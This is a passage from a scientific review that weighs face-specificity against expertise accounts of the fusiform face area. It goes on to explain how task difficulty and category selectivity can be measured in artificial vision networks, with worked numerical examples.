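In 2000 Tarr and Gauthier proposed that FFA could stand for "flexible fusiform area". They described the area's role as fine categorisation that expertise has made automatic, meaning that an expert makes the fine distinction without being asked to. Without this automaticity, the proposal would not explain why faces activate the area even when people only look at them.

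The proposal allows for two effects. If the level of categorisation is enough by itself, asking a more specific question about ordinary objects should raise the area's response in anyone. If practice is also necessary, the response should rise only in people who have mastered the category.

### More specific questions about ordinary objects

In 1997, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of level of categorisation by asking people whether a picture matched an everyday label such as "bird" or a specific one such as "robin". Wong, Palmeri and colleagues report in *Beyond Shape* (2009) that the specific labels produced more activity in a wide range of regions on the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes. Op de Beeck and colleagues found no such difference in 2000, when their participants matched objects either by kind or as particular examples. Wong and colleagues point out that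 people seldom classify common objects so specifically. The specific labels may therefore have produced more activity because the task was less familiar.

The 1997 study of the face area already partly controlled for level of categorisation. In one test, participants looked for repeats in a series of faces or a series of hands, so they had to tell similar things apart in both conditions. The area still responded more to faces than to hands.

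Rhodes, Byatt and colleagues (2004), in *Is the Fusiform Face Area Specialized for Faces, Individuation, or Expert Individuation?*, compared responses to faces with responses to butterflies and moths, which look much alike. The fusiform face area responded more to faces even when participants had to tell the insects apart, and it did so in butterfly experts too.

Watson, Huis in 't Veld and de Gelder (2016), in *The Neural Basis of Individual Face and Object Perception*, asked 16 people to consider whether two photographs showed the same individual face or shoe. Each pair appeared for 0.8 seconds, with one photograph from the front and the other in three-quarter view, so participants couldn't match the images point by point. A part of the right fusiform gyrus at the usual location of the face area responded more to faces. But participants gave no answers, so there is no record of how well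 they did or whether the faces were harder. Faces and shoes were categorised at the same level, but most people have more practice telling faces apart.

Turning a face upside down makes it harder to recognise but changes few of its visual features, so if the face area responded to difficulty, it should respond more to inverted faces. Watson and colleagues found the opposite near the usual location of the face area, although a region further back in the fusiform gyrus did respond more to inverted faces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, collected 19 results from different experiments. Seven showed a larger response to upright faces, ten showed no significant difference, and two showed a larger response to inverted faces. These results are poor support for the difficulty explanation, but they don't favour the face explanation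 over the expertise one, because inversion also disrupts the holistic processing that comes with practice.

Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher (2004), in *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification*, compared detecting an object with identifying it, for faces and several other categories. Activity in the face area correlated from trial to trial with both detecting and identifying faces. For most other objects, successful identification correlated with activity in other parts of visual cortex. Detecting a face requires only a coarse distinction, so its link with the area is hard to explain if the area's role is fine-grained identification. A defender of the expertise hypothesis can reply that people start to identify any face they notice. That reply doesn't explain the results for other objects, but how much those results count against the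 hypothesis depends on whether the participants were really experts.

### Greebles

To study practice from the beginning, Gauthier and Tarr needed objects that nobody had seen before. They used Greebles, computer-generated figures with a body and a few protruding parts in a fixed arrangement. The shape of the body determines a Greeble's family, the direction of the parts determines its gender, and the exact shapes of the parts distinguish one individual from another.

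At first, people take longer to check a Greeble's individual name than its family name. Training usually continues for eight to ten sessions, until the two take about equally long. In 1999, Gauthier and colleagues scanned people before and after such training. Before training, the face area responded more to faces than to objects, but not more to Greebles than to objects. After training, it responded more to both faces and Greebles than to objects. Because the Greebles hadn't changed, their image features alone can't explain the new response. Task difficulty can't explain it either, because the participants had become faster.

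Kanwisher objected that Greebles look like faces. Seeing something as a face can be enough to activate the area. *Neural mechanisms underlying visual pareidolia processing* describes studies in which the face area responded when people saw illusory faces. In 2011, Brants and colleagues trained eight people on Greebles and found support for the objection. The face area responded more to upright than to inverted Greebles both before and after training, as it did for faces. After training, all the participants said that Greebles looked like faces, whether or not the experimenters had encouraged them to see Greebles as living individuals. Brants and colleagues concluded that resemblance to faces, not expertise, had produced the response.

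Liu and colleagues suspected that Brants and colleagues had used an unsuitable training procedure, so they compared two published procedures in groups of eight. They used asymmetric Greebles to reduce the resemblance to faces.

One group learned genders, families and ten individual names. By the sixth session, its members checked all three about equally fast, and they finished with response times of about half a second. The other group learned genders and 20 individual names, and had to recognise ten further Greebles as having no name. That group finished with response times of about one second, and never became as fast for individuals as for gender. In the scans, during which people only looked at pictures, the response to Greebles was larger after training in the faster group only. The response to faces didn't change.

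This is useful evidence against a simple effect of difficulty, because the increase occurred in the group that found the task easier. It is weaker evidence against an effect of face-likeness. In the faster group, the area responded more to Greebles than to objects even before training (p = 0.014), although Liu and colleagues had predicted this preference only after training. Finding a significant increase in only one group also doesn't establish that the groups differ. The test's error term has 110 degrees of freedom for a group of eight people, which suggests that the analysis treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent. That would make the result look more reliable than it is.

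They also tested for neural adaptation, which is a weaker response to something after the same cells have responded to something similar. In the faster group, the response to faces shown just after Greebles was lower after training than before (t(7) = 2.01, p = 0.04). This would be expected if the Greebles had engaged the same cells as faces. But the p-value is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

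### Experts in cars and birds

Cars and birds look nothing like faces, so studying experts in them avoids the problem with Greebles. Gauthier and Kanwisher designed such a study together, knowing that they disagreed about the likely result. Gauthier scanned 16 experts at Yale and Kanwisher scanned three in Boston. In every participant, the face area responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects. It also responded more to cars than to birds in car experts, and more to birds than to cars in bird experts.

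Testing both groups with both categories is a factorial design in which the viewer's expertise is one of the factors. Write C₁ and B₁ for the car experts' responses to cars and birds, and C₂ and B₂ for those of the bird experts. The effect of expertise is then

(C₁ − B₁) − (C₂ − B₂).

Suppose that cars evoke *k* more activity than birds in everyone because of their shape, and that expertise adds *e* to a person's response to their own category. The difference between cars and birds is then *k* + *e* in car experts and *k* − *e* in bird experts. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2*e*, so the design removes the effect of image features such as shape. But if experts also pay more attention to their own category, and this adds *a* to the response, the result is 2(*e* + *a*), which still includes the effect of attention.

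Attention became Kanwisher's main concern about the study. According to Gauthier, Kanwisher chose not to be an author when it appeared in 2000, and then planned a replication with Yaoda Xu. The first study had shown pictures in blocks of one category, which might have encouraged experts to concentrate more during their favourite one. Xu used a design that she and Kanwisher thought less likely to have this problem. Her 2005 paper still reported "a strong expertise effect in the right FFA", and Kanwisher again declined to be an author. This history comes from Gauthier, who is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check the published results.

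Later experiments varied attention directly. In 2010 Harel and colleagues found that the effects of car expertise extended well beyond the face area and became weaker when the cars were irrelevant to the task. McGugin, Gauthier and colleagues then made a competing task more demanding in two experiments. The effect of expertise shrank in most visual areas but remained robust in the middle part of the face area. Attention therefore explains some of the difference between experts and novices, but probably not all of it. Gauthier also points out that faces attract attention too, so the same objection applies to the original contrast between faces and objects.

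The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Gauthier and colleagues usually report a correlation between how well people recognise cars and how strongly the face area responds to them. A meta-analysis of five studies gave an average correlation of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.65), so differences in expertise account for about 29% of the variation in this response between people. The highest correlation in a 2014 study was also 0.54.

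Kanwisher called the effect small, which is compatible with a strong correlation, because a correlation measures how consistently the response rises with expertise, not how close it comes to the response to faces. For example, suppose four people had expertise scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their face areas responded to cars at 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, and in all of them to other objects at 1.0 and to faces at 2.0. The correlation would be perfect, but even the best expert's response to cars would be much closer to the response to other objects than to the response to faces.

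Several studies found no effect of expertise. Grill-Spector and colleagues included car experts, but Gauthier objects that they measured expertise with modern cars and then showed antique ones in the scanner. Her group later found that experts in modern cars processed modern cars holistically but not antique ones. She also criticises two experiments that trained people on artificial objects and found no effect, because they had samples of six and nine people. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to much of the training evidence for an expertise effect, including the study by Liu and colleagues, which used groups of eight.

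Ordinary fMRI cannot distinguish a response to cars in the face area itself from one in neighbouring tissue, because the scanner blurs the two together. In 2012, McGugin and colleagues scanned 25 participants at high resolution and, in the 12 with the largest face areas, measured the effect of car expertise in successive rings around the centre. The effect was present within an area of 200 square millimetres and absent beyond it, much as the preference for faces stops at the edge of the face area. In the 2014 study, the correlation was still 0.44 when they included only face-selective voxels in the central 25 square millimetres.

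Gauthier infers from this that the same neurons respond to faces and to cars. Tsao and colleagues had found a face patch in monkeys where almost every recorded cell preferred faces. If human patches are similar, they contain few other cells that could produce the response to cars. But this argument relies on a comparison between species, and a minority of cells in each voxel could produce a modest response to cars. Evidence of competition supports her more directly. Looking at cars interferes with experts' ability to process faces at the same time, which suggests that the two depend on something in common.

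*Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists findings for birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters that are similar to those for cars. But real experts chose their field, and may differ from other people in interest, memory and knowledge of names. Training people from scratch removes this problem.

### Ziggerins: the same objects learned in two ways

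Most training experiments compare trained people with people who had no training or much easier training, so a difference between the groups could come from the amount of learning instead of the level of categorisation. Wong and colleagues avoided this confound by giving two groups difficult training on the same objects.

The objects were 72 computer-generated figures called Ziggerins. Each of the six classes had its own arrangement of parts and came in the same 12 styles. Wong and colleagues compare them to six letters printed in 12 fonts. Eighteen people each trained on 36 of the figures for ten one-hour sessions. Nine learned to tell individual figures apart, as people do with faces, and nine learned only the classes, as readers do with letters.

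| | Learning individuals | Learning classes |
|---|---|---|
| Names to learn | Names of individual figures | Names of the six classes |
| Training tasks | Naming, checking names, matching figures to names | Naming, checking names, searching an array of 40 figures |
| Change in the face region located from the group average | Increase | No significant change |
| Change in each person's own face area | No significant change | No significant change |
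| Change elsewhere in the nearby visual cortex | No consistent pattern | Increase towards the midline, decrease towards the sides |

All 18 participants looked for repeated figures while being scanned, before and after training. The figures came from different classes in some blocks and from a single class in others, where participants had to tell similar figures apart. Wong and colleagues subtracted the response to familiar objects from the response to Ziggerins, then calculated how much this difference changed after training.

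The people who had learned individuals showed a larger change than the other group (p = 0.041) in a region of the right fusiform gyrus that responded more strongly to faces on average across the participants. Within that group, the increase was significant when the figures all came from one class (p = 0.036) but not when they came from different classes. The difference between the groups most likely came from what each had learned to do with the figures. Shape can't explain it because both groups saw the same objects, and difficulty during the scan can't explain it because they did about equally well.

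However, when Wong and colleagues located the face area in each participant separately, as the 1997 study had done, they found no significant effect of training there. The increase was in voxels next to each person's face area and partly overlapping it, in a direction that varied between participants. The group average had blurred these locations together. The experiment therefore shows that learning to recognise individuals instead of classes changes the fusiform gyrus, but it does not show that this learning recruits the fusiform face area.

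Wong and colleagues suggest that the training was too short. Their participants had the same number of sessions as earlier participants trained on Greebles, but divided them among six classes, so they had about a sixth as much experience with each class. This explanation is possible, and longer training could test it, but for now the result in the face area itself is negative.

They also measured how strongly people processed the figures as wholes. Across all 18 participants, this measure correlated at 0.70 with the increase in the group-defined region when the figures came from one class. The correlation fell to 0.53 without two extreme participants. Some of the correlation reflects the difference between the groups, since the people who had learned individuals tended to score higher on both measures. Among those nine people alone, the correlation was 0.50 and not significant.

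The groups' training differed in more than the level of categorisation. Only the people who learned classes practised searching a crowded array, which uses peripheral vision. Activity in this group increased in the parts of visual cortex nearer the midline, which Wong and colleagues note respond more strongly to coarse images in peripheral vision. The search task may therefore have caused the increase, whatever names the participants were learning. An experiment that gave both groups the same tasks and displays, and varied only the names, would separate the effect of searching from the effect of naming.

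In their interpretation, some regions of visual cortex start out better suited to a task than others. When people repeatedly do that task with one category, the best-suited region comes to respond to the category automatically. A response that comes from past task demands can then look like a preference for the category. This makes the confound harder to remove than the controls in the previous section suggest, because giving everyone the same task during the scan doesn't equalise what they have already learned to do with the pictures.

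### Memory load in the face area

The demands of the current task also affect the face area. In *Face Processing in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, Haeger, Pouzat and colleagues (2021) scanned 25 people during a memory task, 13 of whom had lifelong trouble recognising faces. On each trial, participants saw four pictures, of which one, two or four were faces and the rest were scrambled images. After a blank delay of six to ten seconds, they saw a single face and decided whether it had been among the four pictures. The task became harder with more faces to remember.

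| Faces to remember | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.27 s |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 s |
| 4 | 77% | 1.58 s |

Haeger and colleagues located the face area in each participant's right hemisphere with a separate localizer that compared faces with objects and houses. Activity in this area rose with memory load. The rise while the pictures were on the screen proves little, because a higher load also meant more faces to look at. During the delay, when no faces were visible, the effect of load was smaller but still significant (p = 0.016). The effect was similar in people with and without face-recognition problems. A nearby area that responds most strongly to places showed no effect of load in either phase, so a general increase in effort throughout visual cortex probably doesn't explain the result.

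The face area is therefore both category-selective and sensitive to demand, and finding one doesn't rule out the other. For example, if its response rises with load, that doesn't show that its preference for faces was really an effect of difficulty.

The result has two weaknesses. First, the fMRI signal lags, so part of the response to the pictures continues into the delay. The analysis modelled the two phases separately, but may not have separated them completely. Second, Haeger and colleagues had participants remember only faces, so their experiment can't show whether the area's activity would also rise when people had to remember more houses. If it did, that would suggest a general effect of demand. If it rose only for faces, the area would resemble region C in the previous section, where difficulty increases the response to one category.

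### What is still open

The evidence counts against the idea that the face area's response depends only on task difficulty or the level of categorisation. The area responds more strongly to faces than to hands, shoes or insects, even when people have to make fine distinctions among those objects, and in the Greeble experiments its response grew as the task became easier. There is also good evidence that experience with other objects can change its response, although much of that evidence comes from Gauthier and her collaborators, and the training experiments are small.

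It is still unclear how much of the area's preference for faces comes from practice. Practice alone can't easily explain the strong responses to animals in the ranking by Ritchie and colleagues, because most people have little experience telling individual animals apart. But experience does seem to matter for faces. Gauthier reports that when her group varied people's experience with faces of an unfamiliar race, the area's response to those faces came to correlate with how well people recognised them, about as strongly as it does for cars.

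Gauthier argues that the two sides are partly answering different questions. The area's preference for faces is an observation, and expertise is a hypothesis about where that preference comes from, so they could both be right. She allows for inherited influences on the area's location and connections. If faces still produced a much larger response than another category with which people had equal experience, practice could not explain the whole preference. But, as she says, nobody knows how much experience with cars would equal an ordinary person's experience with faces. Researchers can't equalise people's experience with the two categories, but they can train an artificial network on the same number of images of each, with equally specific labels.

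## What difficulty can mean inside a vision network

A person may process the same photograph differently when deciding whose face it shows than when deciding whether it shows a face. A feedforward network can't do this, because its units respond to the image before anyone asks a question about the output. Changing the question therefore doesn't change their activations.

### Why effort can't explain a unit's response

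Each layer of a feedforward network works only on the output of the layer before it, so the activation of any unit can be written as

a = f(x; w),

where x is the image and w stands for the weights between the image and the unit. The weights stop changing when training ends, and from then on the image alone determines the activation.

Suppose a network has two sets of output units that receive input from the same final hidden layer. One set is used to answer "face or chair?" and the other to name one of 200 people. A unit in an earlier layer gives the same response to a photograph whichever set the researcher uses. If the researcher crossed category with question, as in factorial experiments with people, the question would have exactly zero effect on every unit below the output. This result wouldn't show whether demand shaped those units, because changing the question doesn't change their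 input.

A feedforward model also spends the same time and computation on every image, whether easy or hard, as Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*. In fMRI, a region can show a larger signal for faces simply because people take longer over them, but a feedforward network can't produce a larger response this way.

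This leaves three ways for demand to affect a unit. The most important is training, which sets w. In the opening example, the demand explanation was that the unit came to prefer faces because the network had to learn fine distinctions among them. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, provide some evidence that the training task affects how much of a network is used. They added penalties to the training error for using more filters, layers and processing steps. Under most penalty settings, networks trained on small photographs used more of all three than networks trained on handwritten digits, which are easier to classify. But the two sets of images also differ in content and in how much members of a class vary, so difficulty may not be the cause.

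Demand can also come from the image. For example, a unit that responds to low contrast will respond more to a chair in fog. Finally, a researcher can add components that feed the question into the network or let the amount of processing vary. Without such components, a claim that a unit "responds to difficulty" can only be about images or training.

### Loss, margin and entropy

A researcher who wants to compare easy and hard images needs a measure of difficulty. The simplest ones use the network's output. The last layer gives each possible answer k a score, z_k, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

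p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Three measures follow from these numbers:

loss = −ln p_correct

margin = highest score − second-highest score

entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The loss is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The margin is small when the top two answers are nearly tied. The entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. Only the loss requires the correct label.

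These measures can rank the same images differently. The table gives made-up probabilities for four images, with three possible answers each.

| Image | Correct answer | Second answer | Third answer | Loss | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.89 | 0.39 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
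| S | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 0.39 |

Q and R have the same loss, but Q is harder by margin and R is harder by entropy. The network is confident but wrong on image S, so S is the hardest of the four by loss but as easy as P by margin and entropy. A researcher who matches faces and chairs on entropy could therefore get many more errors in one category than in the other.

Confidence can also vary when accuracy doesn't. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, trained 25 copies of each of three types of network to judge which way striped patterns tilted. They raised the contrast of the patterns, which improves accuracy, and made them noisier or more variable, which lowers it. The two changes cancelled out, so accuracy stayed near 70%. Confidence still rose in all three types and averaged more than 0.9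 in most conditions.

This happened because the networks' outputs became both further apart and more spread out. Suppose that a positive output is correct, and that the outputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If both numbers double, 69% of the outputs are still positive, but the outputs are twice as far from zero on average, so the network's confidence formula gives higher values. If one category's photographs have both higher contrast and more variation than another's, the network may classify them with more confidence but no more accuracy.

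### Prediction depth and early exits

Other measures use the layers below the output. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, proposed prediction depth, which is roughly the layer at which the network's answer is settled. To calculate it, they recorded every training image's activations at a series of layers. For a new image, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer.

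For example, suppose a six-layer network answers "cat", and the labels found after successive layers are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat. The prediction depth is 4. The match at layer 2 doesn't count because the label changed back to dog at layer 3.

Prediction depth agreed with other signs of difficulty. Images with greater depth had smaller margins on average (a correlation of −0.70 in one set of networks), and networks generally learned them later. Depth also varied with whether an image had been in the training set. Pictures of ostriches, for instance, were hard for a network to label as birds if it hadn't been trained on them, but easy to group with other birds if it had. A difficulty score therefore depends on the network and its training as well as the image.

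Every layer runs for every image, so the score does not show that the network works harder on some images. Depth describes when a particular procedure can read the final answer from the activations. Later layers may make the answer worse. Baldock and colleagues picked 100 images that were hard to classify when new but easy to group with their class during training. The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while the labels found at the fourth layer were right for 98%. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) calls this kind of failure "overthinking".

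An early-exit network does vary its computation. It has extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. Easy images therefore take less computation, but activations become harder to compare. Suppose a unit beyond the first exit responds at 1.0 to every image that reaches it. If 30% of faces and 80% of chairs leave at that exit, and the researcher counts a missing activation as zero, the unit's average will be 0.7 for faces and 0.2 for chairs. It will look strongly face-selective even though it responds equally to the faces and chairs that reach it. Running every image through all the layers removes this effect.

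### Steps to settle in recurrent networks

A recurrent network has loops, so it can process the same image several times. Its activation at step t depends on the image and on its own state at the previous step:

h_t = g(x, h_{t−1}; w).

Another measure of difficulty is the number of steps a recurrent network needs to reach a decision. Spoerer and colleagues had their network give probabilities after each step and stopped it when the entropy of those probabilities fell below a chosen threshold. They counted the number of steps to that point as its reaction time. A lower threshold made the network slower and more accurate, much as people are when they take more care.

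Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, measured how uncertain a network was throughout a run instead of choosing a stopping point. They trained it to report its uncertainty ε at each step, and defined its reaction time as the area under the uncertainty curve:

ξ = ∫₀ᵀ ε(t) dt.

A network that stays uncertain for most of the run gets a high ξ, even if it eventually answers correctly. In a maze task, the network had to decide whether a path joined two marked places. Its activity spread gradually along the path, and ξ was higher for longer paths (r = 0.84), although the network solved almost every maze.

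In Butkus and colleagues' networks, the final answer was a weighted average of the answers at five steps, with weights the network learned. "Time used" was the average step number under the same weights. When they made images harder to classify by covering 20% of each one, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%, but time used rose only from 2.73 to 2.87 steps. Because the network always ran all five steps, time used measures how much the answer depended on later steps, not how much computation the network did.

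More processing steps don't always help a network with a hard image. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained on images with unchanging noise gained nothing from extra processing, whereas people take longer over such images. The paper suggests that people may use the time to average out noise in their nervous systems, and the networks had no such internal noise.

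### How well these measures track human response times

In Spoerer and colleagues' test, 20 people classified 96 photographs as showing something animate or inanimate. The researchers fitted each network's entropy threshold to response times from some people and images, then tested it on others. They gave the feedforward networks classifiers at eight depths so that these networks could also finish early. The recurrent network trained on a set of everyday object categories predicted the response times better than every feedforward network they tried. No network predicted a person's response times as well as the other participants' average times did.

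Later studies reported the strength of the relation for two other measures.

| Measure | Source | What people judged | Correlation with response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the uncertainty curve | Goetschalckx and colleagues | Whether two dots were on the same object | 0.31 |
| Area under the uncertainty curve | Goetschalckx and colleagues | Which basket a falling ball would land in | 0.31 |
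| Area under the uncertainty curve | Goetschalckx and colleagues | Whether a scene was natural or man-made | 0.19 |
| Time used | Butkus and colleagues | Which of ten kinds of thing a photograph showed | 0.30 |

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, looked for signs of difficulty in a network with a fixed number of layers that takes in several pictures at once. In each set of three pictures, two showed the same object from different viewpoints, and the network matched human accuracy at picking the odd one out. Its solution layer is the earliest layer at which comparing the pictures' activations gives the right answer, provided that all later layers give it too. This resembles prediction depth, except that the answer must be correct.

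Bonnen and colleagues report that measures taken from the network predicted both people's accuracy and their response times. One measure was how much more confident the network was about the matching pair of pictures than about the other pairs. When the researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by this difference, people were right on 63.0% of trials in the lowest group and 92.5% in the highest. The correlation across the groups was 0.83, but it isn't comparable with those in the table, because it concerns accuracy and because averaging within groups removes much of the scatter between trials.

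Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, also found that fixed-depth networks can carry information about human processing. They tested 18 language models and two vision networks. Adding measures of how the answer developed from layer to layer improved predictions of human behaviour, such as accuracy and response time, over those based on the final output alone. The vision test was exploratory, to check whether the approach would extend beyond text. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence for its measures to be related to human response times, even though the recurrent network did best in the 2020 comparison.

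A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variation, so these measures are poor substitutes for timing people. Some of the remaining variation has nothing to do with vision, because people in the data that Butkus and colleagues used had to find the right label among ten around the picture and click on it. But difficulty also differs between people and networks. People recognised horses quickly, while Butkus and colleagues' network recognised them slowly. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, note that networks and people make errors on different individual images, and that networks rely more on texture and perform worse than people when an image is degraded. Faces and chairs matched for difficulty in people may therefore still differ in difficulty for the network.

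### The trap of controlling for a network's own loss

A unit's apparent preference for faces may be an effect of difficulty. Including each image's loss as a covariate, or comparing only faces and chairs with equal loss, can remove a real preference along with any effect of difficulty, because the loss depends on the network's own activations, including that of the unit under study.

Suppose a simplified network decides whether a picture contains an object or is empty. Its score for "object" minus its score for "empty" equals the activation *a* of a single unit. The correct answer is always "object", so the loss is ln(1 + e^−a). The unit responds to the shape of faces and, less strongly, to chairs. Blurring a picture weakens its response to both. The table shows three faces and three chairs at the same three levels of blur, with made-up human error rates.

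| Image | Activation | Network's loss | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1, sharp | 3 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Face 2, slightly blurred | 2 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Face 3, very blurred | 1 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Chair 1, sharp | 2 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Chair 2, slightly blurred | 1 | 0.31 | 5% |
| Chair 3, very blurred | 0 | 0.69 | 10% |

The average activation is 2 for faces and 1 for chairs. If the researcher matches pictures on loss, face 2 is paired with chair 1, and face 3 with chair 2. Both pictures in each pair produce the same activation, so the preference disappears. The researcher would conclude that the unit responds only to difficulty, although it responds more to faces at every level of blur. If the researcher matches on human errors instead, the pictures in each pair have the same blur, and the face produces 1.0 more activation than the chair in all three pairs.

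The correction fails because category affects the loss through the activation, so holding the loss constant also holds the activation constant. Correcting for the margin or the entropy would cause the same problem. Correcting fMRI data for response time carries a similar risk when the region's own activity affects how fast people respond.

In a real network, thousands of units contribute to the loss, so controlling for the loss usually removes only part of any one unit's preference. It can also make a unit appear to have a preference when it has none. Suppose the margin is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from one unit and *b* from another. The first unit has no preference, because *a* is 0 for half the images in each category and 1 for the other half. The second unit prefers faces, so *b* is 1 for faces and 0 for chairs. Faces and chairs overlap only at a margin of 1, where *a* is 0 for every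 face and 1 for every chair, so the first unit appears to prefer chairs.

The remedy is to measure difficulty independently of the network. Butkus and colleagues did this to check whether their network and people were slow on the same images merely because those images were hard. For each of 10,000 photographs, they measured the disagreement among about 50 people over the label. Controlling for this disagreement reduced the correlation between network time and human response time only from 0.299 to 0.258. Because the human labels didn't depend on the network's activations, the correction didn't remove part of the network's own response.

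An external measure of difficulty has to vary over the images that the researcher wants to compare. In their control, everyone gave the same label for 3,565 of the photographs, so disagreement can't show which of these were harder. Yet network time correlated with human response time at 0.213 even among these photographs.

The measure can also come from other networks. A consistency score, which Baldock and colleagues used, is the proportion of networks that classify an image correctly when it was left out of their training:

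consistency = correct networks / all networks that did not train on the image.

They also found that an image's prediction depth in one network predicted how far 24 separately trained networks agreed in their answers to it, so difficulty is partly shared across networks. Prediction depths agreed more closely between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and one without filters. A similar network therefore gives a more relevant measure of difficulty, but it is more likely to share the original network's bias. If both networks have face-preferring units that reduce their loss on faces, matching images on the second network's loss can reproduce the original problem.

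Measuring difficulty by human performance has a related weakness, because people's long experience with faces makes face tasks easier for them. Faces and chairs can therefore have equal error rates even when the pictures aren't equally clear. Measuring difficulty with both people and several differently trained networks would show whether a unit's preference depends on the measure. Researchers can also apply known amounts of blur or occlusion to both categories, a check that doesn't rely on anyone's errors, although the same amount of blur may remove more useful detail from one category than from the other.

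### Attention, recurrence and prompts

The argument that effort can't explain a unit's response depends on a = f(x; w). If a network receives a task signal q as well as an image, the equation becomes

a = f(x, q; w),

and the same image can produce different activations during different tasks. One way to build this is to multiply the activations of some units by a task-dependent gain, as a simple model of attention. A unit that responds at 2.0 to a face would respond at 3.0 if the question "who is this?" raised its gain to 1.5. The task would then have changed the response while the image and weights stayed the same.

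Some mechanisms that engineers call attention don't have this effect. A transformer divides an image into patches, and attention determines how much each patch's processing draws on the other patches. If the network receives a single image and no instructions, the image determines those attention values too, so a = f(x; w) still holds.

The network that Bonnen and colleagues tested applies attention across images as well. In pairs of pictures, they found that the features of two views of the same object became more alike in later layers, while those of different objects became less alike. The response to one picture can therefore depend on the other picture shown with it. If a localizer showed faces in pairs of the same person but chairs in pairs of different chairs, researchers could mistake units that respond to matching pairs for face units.

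*Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting* explains that a unit's activity in a recurrent network depends on the network's current state as well as on the stimulus. If an earlier cue has put the network in a different state, the same picture can produce a different response. But if the network always starts from the same state and has no internal noise, the picture and the weights determine the whole sequence of activations. A researcher can then change how long the network runs, but not what it does at each step.

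Run time matters when researchers reduce a unit's sequence of activations to one number. Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 at every step, and the network stops after four steps for faces and two for chairs. The unit's total is 4.0 for faces and 2.0 for chairs, while its average per step is 1.0 for both. Like an fMRI signal that grows with the duration of activity, the total depends on how long the unit is active as well as how strongly it responds. Comparing the categories at each step shows whether the unit responds more strongly to faces.

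Networks that accept text allow the most direct comparison with experiments on people, because a researcher can show the same photograph with an easy question and then with a hard one. Whether the question can affect a particular unit depends on the network's design. In the language models that Hu and colleagues tested, the activations at each position in the text depend on what came before it. If a model of this type also takes in image patches, the question can change how the model processes them only if it comes before the image. A question placed after the image can still affect later activations. In many systems, a separate vision network processes the picture before any text is involved, so its units respond to a face in the same way whether the question is "is this a face?" or "who is this?".

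## Finding category-selective units in vision networks

To find category-selective units in a network, researchers borrow the functional localizer from brain imaging. A network is easier to test than a person because its activations contain no measurement noise, the researcher can record every unit, and there is no task to choose. But the researcher still has to choose the pictures, the statistical test and the threshold, and these choices affect which units count as selective and how many.

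### The localizer step by step

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, ran a standard human localizer on 35 trained vision networks. They found face units as follows:

1. They took 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 pictures of scrambled objects.
2. They passed every picture through the network and recorded each unit's activation.
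3. For each unit, they compared the activations for faces with those for every other category in turn, using a t-test. The t-value is the difference between two averages divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary with the choice of pictures.
4. They kept the units with a t-value above 7 in all five comparisons.
5. They tested these units on a different set of pictures, with 80 each of faces, bodies, scenes and objects.

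Five separate comparisons remove units with broader preferences, such as those that respond to anything alive. Scrambling destroys an object's shape but keeps some simpler properties of the picture, so the scrambled pictures help identify units that respond only to those properties. They can't show whether a unit responds to a detached eye or mouth, because that requires scrambled faces.

The last step is necessary because a layer can have tens of thousands of units, and some will happen to favour the particular faces in the first set. Units selected on those pictures will always show a preference there, so testing whether the preference is general requires new pictures.

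### The selectivity index and d-prime

Researchers use two common measures of how strongly a unit prefers faces. Write F and N for its average activations to faces and to other pictures, and σ_F and σ_N for the standard deviations, which measure how much the activations vary within each group. Then

selectivity index = (F − N) / (F + N)

d′ = (F − N) / √((σ_F² + σ_N²) / 2).

The second measure, d-prime, compares the difference between the averages with the spread around them. The table gives made-up activations for three units.

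| | Four faces | Four chairs | F | N | Index | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit X | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Unit Y | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Unit Z | 11, 12, 12, 13 | 10, 11, 11, 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.04 | 1.41 |

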